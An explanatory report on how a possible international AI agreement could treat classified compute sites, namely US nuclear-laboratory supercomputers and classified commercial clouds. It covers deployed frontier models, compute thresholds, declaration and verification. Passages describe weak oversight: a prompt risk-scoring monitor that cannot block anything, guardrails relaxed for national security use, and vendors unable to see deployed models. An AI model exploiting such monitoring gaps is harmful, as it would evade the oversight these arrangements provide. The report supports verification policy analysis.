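# Government-owned classified supercomputers and classified commercial clouds as exempt sites under an AI agreement

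## What are the two kinds of site, and what would an exemption cover?

The United States government uses some of the most capable AI models for secret work, and it runs them in two kinds of place. One is a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which the government owns and a contractor operates. The other is a classified cloud region, a group of data centres that a company operates to sell computing services to government customers with security clearances. If governments agree to limit AI, military and intelligence agencies will probably ask to keep some of this computing away from foreign monitors. Exempt compute is AI computing power that an agreement leaves outside some or all of its limits or monitoring, usually for national security reasons.

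No such agreement exists, but there are proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft articles for one, to be adopted by a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. They concede that the political will for their draft is missing. The machines, contracts and security rules are real, but anything said here about how an agreement would treat them is hypothetical.

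### Who owns and runs the computers

Three laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. They work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for those weapons. The government owns their supercomputers, including Venado at Los Alamos and El Capitan at Livermore, but contractor staff run them. The government sets objectives for the contractors to meet. According to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, this arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the Army's Corps of Engineers used contracts to attract the scientists it needed, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the arrangement law.

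Most of the contractors are companies that exist only to do this job. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists their parent organisations: Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University for Los Alamos; Honeywell for Sandia; and Bechtel, the University of California and two engineering firms for Livermore. NNSA periodically opens these contracts to competition, so a laboratory's operator can change while its computers stay in place under the same owner.

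A cloud customer, by contrast, rents computing from a company. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the Pentagon's rules for cloud security, and its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025) counts something as a cloud service only if one organisation offers it to another. Hardware that an organisation assembles for its own use does not qualify. For Secret work, the company must keep the entire infrastructure dedicated and separate from the rest of its business, and it needs a contract with a federal department before it can offer the service. DISA still expects the service to be an exact or close copy of what the company sells commercially. Military commands, civilian agencies and defence contractors can all use the same service, which they reach over private connections to SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for Secret communications, or over other approved circuits.

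Approval takes two steps. DISA gives the service a provisional authorisation, and then each customer's own official accepts the risk of putting that customer's work on it. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes its authorisation as reusable, which shortens the wait for each new customer. The authorisation covers only the particular service, not the whole company or the building. One service can also run on another. DISA gives the example of one company's software running on a second company's platform in a third company's data centre, with DISA's requirements binding all three. This can make it harder to say whose computer it is than at a weapons laboratory, since three companies may each own part of the system.

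The two kinds of site are not entirely distinct. DISA's rules also provide for government-owned clouds, some of them operated by contractors, and for commercially owned clouds on military premises. These mixed cases would quickly complicate an exemption based only on ownership.

### Secrecy levels and air gaps

Most American secrets fall under *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009), which sets three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. An authorised official must decide to classify the information, which has to come from the government or someone working for it, or be under the government's control. No information may stay classified indefinitely.

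Restricted Data is a separate category with its own statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The definition on the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is restricted from the moment it is created until the government removes it from the category. Scher and colleagues, who cite the rule as a precedent for controlling AI research, point out that a private company can create Restricted Data by accident. An AI model further trained on weapons design data would presumably need the same protection as the data.

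The Pentagon has another scale for cloud services, DISA's impact levels, which run 2, 4, 5 and 6. Levels 2 to 5 cover unclassified information of rising sensitivity, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers information up to Secret. For anything higher, DISA's guide refers readers to services that the intelligence community offers. The scale has no IL7, but the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, used the term in May 2026 when it announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its "IL6" and "IL7" networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". An agreement that exempted "IL7 systems" would therefore use a term that DISA's scale does not define.

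Classified networks are air-gapped, meaning they are separated from the public internet and from networks of lower classification. A company therefore can't serve a model to Secret users from its ordinary data centres. Someone has to copy the model's weights onto the classified network. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and a large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Whoever holds the weights can run the model or train it further. The air gap also hinders monitoring, because a device inside it can't report to a treaty body over the internet.

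### What an agreement might limit, and why it would count chips

Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. Running a model (inference) uses the finished weights to produce answers without changing them. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which includes later adjustments to a finished model (fine-tuning) as well as the enormous first run. If analysts at a classified site only put questions to a model, the site is running it. If staff change the model's weights to adapt it to their own secret data, they are training it, even if this takes little computing.

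An agreement could regulate training, hardware, finished models or the uses of models. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, concentrated on two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. As an example of rules on finished models, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give compulsory tests of how much a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction, with wide deployment delayed until the developer has dealt with any unmanageable risk. A military would probably resist rules on use most strongly. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect detailed regulation of AI-enabled weapons to stay politically difficult even with the best verification methods available.

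Most proposals, whatever their aim, count chips. An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing hardware, and Harack and colleagues argue that hardware is the easiest to control because it is a physical object. Scher and colleagues add that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development takes thousands of them, and that very few companies can make them. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use computing power as a proxy.

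Hardware is an imperfect proxy for AI capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year as algorithms improve. On that trend, a fixed allowance of exempt chips would, after three years, be equivalent to about 27 times as many chips running today's algorithms. Their draft agreement would also restrict research to try to slow this trend. An agreement that capped only hardware would have to keep lowering its caps to hold capability at the same level.

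Counting needs a unit, because chips differ so much in speed. The draft uses the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip: 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It then defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. In symbols, a cluster whose chips have speeds s₁, s₂, … in trillions of 16-bit operations per second is covered if

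(s₁ + s₂ + …) / 990 > 16,

which works out at a total above 15,840 trillion operations per second. Chips count as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building are enough to cross the line, and the draft's other examples include "every supercomputer".

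Both kinds of site would easily fall within that definition. A weapons laboratory's machine would count even if the laboratory bought it to simulate nuclear explosions, because the draft includes hardware that its owner could use for AI work. The definition is based on capacity, so it would also cover a cloud company's classified region that only runs models for others.

The threshold of 16 fits the draft's limits on training, which are set in total operations. The draft forbids training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for training between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids further training of an existing model above 10²³. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in a faster 8-bit format at half their theoretical speed, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small owners can therefore stay unmonitored without much danger.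 An exempt site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, however, has 625 times that capacity and could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours if the work divided perfectly among its chips.

### Three things "exempt" might mean

A demand for a national security exemption could be a demand for any of three quite different things.

If a site were exempt from the limits, it could do what is forbidden elsewhere, such as training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Other countries could still know its location and size, and could even send inspectors to confirm that it had not grown.

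An exemption from inspection is narrower in that the site would still have to obey the same limits as everyone else, but more worrying in that no foreign inspector could go in to check. Other parties would have to rely on the host's word and whatever they could learn through national technical means, which are a state's own remote ways of gathering information, such as satellites and signals intelligence. The draft offers sensitive military sites lighter checks rather than a full exemption from inspection.

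Exemption from declaration would mean that the host need not admit the site exists. In practice this would include the other two exemptions, since nobody can routinely inspect an undeclared site or hold it to a limit. It would also weaken the agreement beyond the exempt site. If a satellite detected a large unreported data centre, its owner could claim that it was exempt, and the other parties would have no way to tell whether it was a violation. This seems to make exemption from declaration the most dangerous of the three to grant, even if the host only ever uses it for a few modest machines.

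### Three tests for a site

How well a site would suit an exemption depends on three tests, and a site can do well on one and badly on another.

Fencing off concerns whether the parties could keep the exempt computing separate from everything else. The separation has to cover the chips, the network links, the model weights and the work itself. It fails if a company can quietly move an ordinary commercial training run inside, or if a model trained under the exemption is later taken out and sold.

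A declaration is a party's own statement of what it has, where it is and what it is for. Baker and colleagues use "declared" to mean self-reported. A government may find it difficult to be specific enough to be useful without giving away a secret. It could disclose the address of a well-known laboratory without harm, but disclosing the amount of computing behind an intelligence programme might be very damaging.

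Verification is how others find out whether the declaration is true and the rules are kept. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm that the declared uses of chips comply with the rules and establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. Secrecy makes both tasks harder, because the evidence that would reassure a rival may be what the host wants to protect. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. They design their verification schemes on the pessimistic assumptions that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties may have to govern even those uses in detail.

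## Which frontier models run on the weapons laboratories' computers?

OpenAI's o3 is the only frontier model for which there is strong public evidence of use on the weapons laboratories' computers. It has run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, since 2025, and staff at all three laboratories use it there. El Capitan at Livermore is a far bigger machine, but the evidence that any commercial frontier model runs on it is limited and indirect.

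### How Venado became a classified machine

Los Alamos opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built it around 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each combining a conventional processor with a graphics processor of the H100's generation. Another 920 superchips have only conventional processors. If each Grace Hopper counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, Venado has about 160 times the draft agreement's coverage threshold.

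Venado spent its first year on open science, including work on new materials, DNA and disease, and the resilience of the power grid. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computing there, said that the plan had always been to put Venado on the secure network, and that the move came quickly because AI was advancing so fast.

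By then Los Alamos already had a deal with OpenAI. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), published on 30 January, OpenAI committed to work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model" on Venado. The o-series are reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI called Microsoft its preferred partner for computing infrastructure but did not say what Microsoft would do at Los Alamos. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia.

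By the time of installation, OpenAI had a newer model, o3. Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, describes the delivery in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and the model's weights in locked metal briefcases, because the air gap ruled out a download.

Accounts differ on when Venado moved to the classified network. Vox dates the move to August 2025 and reports that staff used the model for many kinds of science before then. The laboratory wrote in May that the machine was moving, and in late August that it had moved "earlier this year". The move may have taken months, or Vox may have mistaken the date of the announcement for the date of the move. If Vox's date is right, the weights of a frontier model were on the machine for about three months before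 it joined the classified network.

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado in the computer's new, classified setting. Thom Mason, the laboratory's director, called this the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. That December, OpenAI wrote in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) that it had deployed "advanced reasoning models" on Venado for researchers across the NNSA laboratories. Public confirmation from both parties is unusual for AI on a classified network.

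Vox reports that the change cut off a number of open research projects, and that this was a big reason for Mission and Vision, two more Los Alamos machines whose design NNSA (2026) set out in July 2026. The same chips were also an open scientific facility one year and a secret one the next. If an agreement exempted a fixed list of sites, the parties would need a rule for machines that move from open to secret use.

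### Who controls the model

Laboratory staff operate the computer, and OpenAI seems to have licensed the model to them rather than handed it over outright. The best evidence is *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), in which Brandon Williams, the head of NNSA, described "a frontier commercial AI model" that government laboratories run under licence. Its guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse some requests, are specially configured for national security work. Williams wrote that only the government receives the model's outputs once it is on the laboratories' air-gapped computers. He named neither the model nor the company, but he linked the words "classified computers" to the Vox article about Venado, so he very probably meant OpenAI's model.

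The special guardrails matter for any agreement that regulates finished models. Classified users may have a version that answers questions the public version refuses, and a foreign government would not necessarily learn much about that version from the company's published safety tests of the public one.

OpenAI kept some say in how the laboratories use the model, at least at the outset. In its January 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security and said that its researchers with security clearances would consult on AI safety. It described the laboratories' nuclear work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. The laboratories also design warheads, and Vox reports that Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network so that staff could use it for weapons research. It is unclear how OpenAI's review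 works on a network that most of its employees can't access.

Another government would most want to know whether OpenAI can take the weights back, and whether the laboratories may copy them to another machine or train the model further. The announcements leave these terms out. Even for this site, the best documented of all, the public knows how the weights arrived but very little about what the laboratories may do with them. Control of the weights partly determines how well anyone could fence off an exempt site.

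### What staff do with it

Most of the official statements about Venado concern plans. Los Alamos said it would use the machine to study the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats once it was on the classified network. In the agency's version of the August announcement (NNSA, 2025), acting administrator Teresa Robbins said NNSA was already using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better, but she gave no results.

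Vox reports that staff chat with the model from their desktop computers, much as the public does with ChatGPT. Officials did not let Vox's reporter, Keating, ask it anything himself. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told him that demand was overwhelming from the start: "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

Use of this sort is inference, but one sentence in the Vox article raises the possibility of training. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and Keating calls the resulting information "training data for artificial intelligence". He doesn't say which AI. He may mean smaller models that the laboratories build for themselves, or he may be using the phrase loosely for documents that staff give a chatbot to read. A more significant possibility is that Los Alamos has fine-tuned o3 on test data,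 which would mean training a frontier model on Restricted Data. Nothing that the laboratory or OpenAI has published supports or excludes that reading.

The latest model that anyone has publicly named on Venado is o3. In December 2026 the news page of Los Alamos National Laboratory carried a headline about one year of partnership with OpenAI, and a line about the laboratories reporting increased use of "super intelligence models" on the machine. The laboratory files much of its ordinary AI news under "Super Intelligence", including a method for detecting attacks on AI systems, so the phrase does not imply an unusually capable model. But o3 came out in April 2025 and OpenAI has released better models since, so it would be odd for heavy users to still rely on it. Either the laboratories are working with an old model or OpenAI has replaced it without naming the successor. A replacement would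 fit in a few briefcases, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing the delivery.

### El Capitan and Tuolumne

El Capitan's main purpose is to simulate nuclear weapons so that the United States can maintain its stockpile without resuming underground tests. It was NNSA's first exascale machine, meaning it can do more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second. Rob Neely, who runs weapon simulation at Livermore, explains in Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* that the extra power lets scientists include real-world complications such as manufacturing imperfections and hostile environments.

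According to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer*, El Capitan cost $600 million, draws 30 megawatts and peaks at 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. HPE built this machine too, but with chips from AMD, Nvidia's competitor. AMD's MI300A combines a conventional processor and a graphics processor in one package. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told reporters that supercomputers like this and machines for training AI have "basically the same building blocks", configured differently.

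According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), HPE began delivering the machine in March 2024, and Livermore accepted it that October. The first users worked on an unclassified network. The laboratory moved El Capitan to classified computing in March 2025, and classified users were running jobs on it by that summer.

Livermore handled its open work differently from Los Alamos. For unclassified research it bought Tuolumne, a machine similar in design to El Capitan and a tenth of its size. Tuolumne ranked tenth in the world when Livermore dedicated the two machines in January 2025. When El Capitan went behind the air gap, outside collaborators still had Tuolumne, which could run much the same software.

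### Is there a frontier model on El Capitan?

At El Capitan's dedication, officials talked about AI mainly as a future use. Bradley Wallin, a deputy director at Livermore, told Axios that the laboratory was still exploring what role AI would play. Nextgov reported that people involved expected El Capitan to help show how large language models could function in national security settings. Eleven months later, OpenAI summarized its work for the laboratories and named only one weapons-laboratory machine, Venado.

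*Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026), a set of slides from April 2026, is the most detailed source on AI at Livermore's computing centre. It describes how staff can get access to a language model, which depends on how secret their work is. For frontier models, the centre provides endpoints, which are network addresses to which programs send requests. These models have FedRAMP High authorisation, the strictest level in the government's general approval scheme for unclassified cloud services. Staff may send them controlled unclassified information but nothing classified, and each user gets $500 a year to spend.

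The centre also hosts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on its classified network and its unclassified ones. Users can also host their own models. The slides show frontier models for unclassified work and open-weight models for classified work, so they are not evidence that a company's secret weights are on El Capitan. Westlund does not specify which classified machines host the open-weight models.

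There is one clue in the same slides, a diagram of a container for AI agents. It has labels for "o3", the "OpenAI API" and Flux, the software that manages El Capitan's jobs. But an agent at Livermore can send queries to a model on another computer, and Venado, which Livermore's staff share, is an obvious candidate. The o3 label is therefore evidence of little more than that Livermore's engineers had o3 in mind when they designed the container.

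The open-weight models may be the harder problem for an agreement. A laboratory can copy them onto any number of classified machines without a company delivering them or granting a special license. A rule that tracked only transfers of weights from AI companies would miss them.

### Aires Tide

NNSA showcases its use of AI with Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the laboratories designed with AI and partly 3D-printed. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* explains that the vehicle measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. In May 2026, scientists dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over an army proving ground in Utah. NNSA (2026) calls both tests successful and describes the vehicle as "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing".

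It is hard to know how much of that is due to AI. NNSA did not publish the costs or identify the earlier project it used for comparison, and 3D printing alone could explain much of the saving over traditional manufacturing. Aires Tide is also a proof of concept that carries instruments, with far looser requirements than a warhead. Still, Williams wants to use the same method to produce new nuclear weapons fast enough to influence adversaries' decisions. If he is right about its promise, the United States would be very reluctant to open this work to inspectors.

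The project also provides the strongest hint of a frontier model on El Capitan. NNSA says that both Venado and El Capitan helped with the design, and Williams refers to classified "computers", in the plural, that hold the licensed model. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes Livermore's share of the work as "AI-enabled payload optimization" together with modelling and simulation. A natural reading is that engineers consulted the language model on Venado and tested the resulting designs in simulations on El Capitan. The optimisation could have used a specialised program with no language model. Outsiders cannot tell from this evidence whether a commercial frontier model has run on El Capitan.

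### Sharing one machine between physics and AI

A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, connected by fast links. To run a program, a user submits a job that specifies the program, the number of nodes and usually a time limit. Software called a scheduler holds jobs in a queue, starts each one when enough nodes are free and reclaims the nodes afterwards. A weapons simulation and the training of a neural network can therefore run at the same time on different nodes, or one after the other on the same nodes. El Capitan's scheduler is Flux, and Livermore also uses a common alternative called Slurm.

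Managers allocate time on El Capitan through a process called the Advanced Technology Computing Campaign, which LeGendre and Bertsch say the laboratories have revised to reduce the overhead for regular users. Some jobs are very large. During testing, a wind tunnel simulation used 4,096 nodes. The Ares code modelled turbulent mixing on a grid of 97.5 billion zones, with four times the throughput of Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, on half as many nodes.

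The scheduler's records show at least the outline of a machine's work. LeGendre and Bertsch chart the number of jobs of each size that El Capitan ran from 1 January to 16 March 2025, just before the laboratory moved it to the classified side. But the number of nodes a job used doesn't show whether it was a simulation or a training run. To tell them apart, someone would need to know which program ran and perhaps what data it used, and on a weapons machine those details may themselves be secret.

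A chatbot fits this system poorly because its model has to stay loaded on the chips to answer questions all day, whereas simulations release their nodes when they finish. Westlund describes a separate environment at Livermore for such persistent services, which can communicate with the schedulers. Los Alamos has not published how much of the Venado supercomputer o3 occupies, so outsiders can't tell how its time is split between the model and other work.

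Physics and AI also mix within a single project. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, a team there ran tens of thousands of quantum calculations a day during Venado's open year and used the results to train new models of the forces between atoms within 24 hours. The models could then replace the slow calculations that had produced their training data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has language-model agents that turn a written request into the input files for a full physics simulation. An exemption for "weapons physics" that excluded AI would force someone to categorize thousands of jobs that involve both. Models of atomic forces are far smaller than o3, so a limit on total training operations would probably not affect them, but a ban on all AI training at the site would.

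Livermore expects to do some training. Westlund says the centre needs hardware to "train or fine-tune AI models on unique lab data", among other things. But only one of the thirteen benchmark programs named in the tests El Capitan had to pass on delivery was a neural network. Most of the others simulated physical systems such as fluids, molecules, the climate and the universe.

Some of the laboratories' machines have even less to do with AI. Lynx, a Livermore cluster that uses conventional processors rather than AI chips, went into service in June 2026 under NNSA's programme for commodity systems (Chen, 2026, *Cornelis-powered Lynx supercomputer enters service at LLNL, expanding NNSA computing capacity*). Under the draft agreement's broad definition, the United States might still have to declare Lynx or request an exemption, even if nobody ever runs a language model on it.

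## Which frontier models run in classified commercial clouds?

The Pentagon has confirmed classified use most clearly for two sets of frontier models, OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok. Anthropic's Claude was in classified use before them, but by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, after a dispute over what the military could do with Claude. Several more companies have agreements to supply models for classified use. The classified clouds have more suppliers than the weapons laboratories, and their customers replace suppliers faster. At the laboratories, there is strong public evidence of only one frontier model, on one machine.

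### Who operates the regions

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle operate clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. In December 2022 the Pentagon picked the same four for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion that lets military offices buy cloud services at every classification level.

Amazon opened its Top Secret-East region in 2014 and calls it the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. The company opened a Secret region in 2017 and had added Top Secret-West and Secret-West by 2025. Having two regions at each level presumably lets a customer keep working if one fails.

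The operator of a classified region needs its own copy of all its software behind the air gap, and staff with security clearances have to bring each update across. A company that supports classified projects needs a clearance too. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work.

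Customers of a classified region can use a model without handling its weights. With Amazon's Bedrock service, the customer's program sends a prompt to a model and gets back an answer. Amazon also sells SageMaker, a service for training and customising models. Amazon lists both services in its plan to spend up to $50 billion on government computing, along with Claude, its own Nova models and several open-weight models. The list also covers Amazon's unclassified government regions, and Amazon published it before the government turned against Anthropic, so it is a poor guide to which models a Top Secret user can choose today. But if agencies can use SageMaker in a classified region, they can train models there, and an agreement couldn't assume that these sites only run finished models.

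### How a model gets inside

The most detailed public description of the process comes from the same lawsuit and concerns Claude Gov, the versions of Claude that Anthropic makes for national security users. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test its security and evaluate its behaviour, using prompts that imitate real work and comparing the responses with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not perform or supervise these tests. Staff can use the model in operations only after it passes.

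From then on, the district court found, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update the model, the company has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and replaces the old one completely. A monitoring program inside the classified system gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. This account rests on Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. If a treaty body asked Anthropic what its classified models were doing, the company could not answer from its own records.

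The user often sees a third company's product. Palantir, a software company, sells the military a system called Maven, and Breaking Defense reports that Claude was already in use on classified networks as part of Maven. An officer who typed a question into Maven could therefore be using Palantir's software, Anthropic's model and a cloud company's chips.

Intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov that June, it said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models. A person familiar with the product confirmed that the models could run in top secret environments, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025).

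### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of the paperwork, much of it heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including logistics, military intelligence and "warfighting". According to Biddle, those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements also provide for the companies and the Pentagon to share information with each other, which is a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale.

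On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Until then, companies could forbid some lawful uses in their usage policies, and the provision was to end that.

The largest batch of agreements came on 1 May 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which are all to provide resources for deploying their products on both IL6 and IL7 networks. Oracle joined a few hours after the other seven. The published purpose is "lawful operational use", which is close to Hegseth's wording. The department did not publish the contracts, so it is unclear whether all eight companies accepted the same terms.

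Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and engineering, told CNBC that the eight agreements included proprietary model companies, open-source ones and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The number of agreements is therefore not a count of frontier models. The proprietary models presumably come from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The open-source suppliers are probably Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that Nvidia backs. Michael called open-source models a new effort for the department.

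The announcement is also weak evidence that any particular model was running. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. The department did not announce when the models would be available or what it would pay.

Better evidence came in September, when Michael spoke to reporters at a defence industry conference. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and reports that he said they found Grok much faster than both. Michael had a strong incentive to praise the replacements, so his comparison is weak evidence of their quality, but it does confirm that people were using ChatGPT and Grok on Maven. He did not specify the versions or which cloud company's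 chips they ran on.

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, is a secure platform for unclassified work and is separate from the classified clouds. The War Department counted more than 1.3 million users in the platform's first five months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's product joined it on 31 August 2026 after months of security testing. Neither the user count nor the launch date measures how much AI the military runs on secret networks, for which the department has published no comparable figures.

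### What OpenAI says it agreed to

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published the next day and amended on 2 March, lists three uses that OpenAI won't allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The company claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

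Part of that claim concerns where the model runs. OpenAI describes the deployment as "cloud-only", meaning it won't put models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone). It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, so keeping the model in a data centre rules them out. This argument is only partly convincing. A weapon that has to react instantly, or that loses its connection, needs its own computer. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to weapons elsewhere, and only the contract and OpenAI's controls would prevent this. OpenAI does not name the cloud company or say who holds the weights.

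The agreement also lets OpenAI run its own "safety stack", the set of controls around a model. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. OpenAI says it can update them and "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. As a third protection, OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". On an air-gapped network, the safety stack probably depends on these staff, because someone with access to the network has to read what the classifiers find and install new ones. OpenAI did not say how many cleared staff it has, whether they can see every prompt, or whether they can stop an operation.

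If it works as OpenAI describes, the company has much more technical control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, whose usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic couldn't enforce. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the reported safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff that the district court quotes. Outsiders can't settle this from what the two parties have published, since OpenAI wrote its account before it had much experience of the deployment.

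The published contract language is looser than the list of red lines. It allows the department to use the system "for all lawful purposes" and forbids it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that later changes in the law won't matter, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. That is plausible for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by its date, January 2023. But "Department policy" has no date attached, and a Pentagon lawyer could read it to mean whatever the policy is at the time.

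The March amendment is firmer on surveillance, barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys commercially. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The terms for using a model can therefore differ between classified customers, even within the Pentagon.

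### How Anthropic lost its place

The dispute with Anthropic began in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

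Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated the company under two laws, section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces and section 4713 of the code on public contracts (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief). Because the designation rests on two laws, two courts have since reached opposite results.

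Both sides gave reasons that went beyond the contract. Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough to operate lethal weapons without human control, and that existing law did not foresee the surveillance that AI makes possible. Michael wrote in a memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later said he was referring to a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call them for permission for any exception to a red line.

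Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch" and could not see its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco, agreed. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, struck down the designation under section 3252, and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. By then the government had largely abandoned its argument about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust the company.

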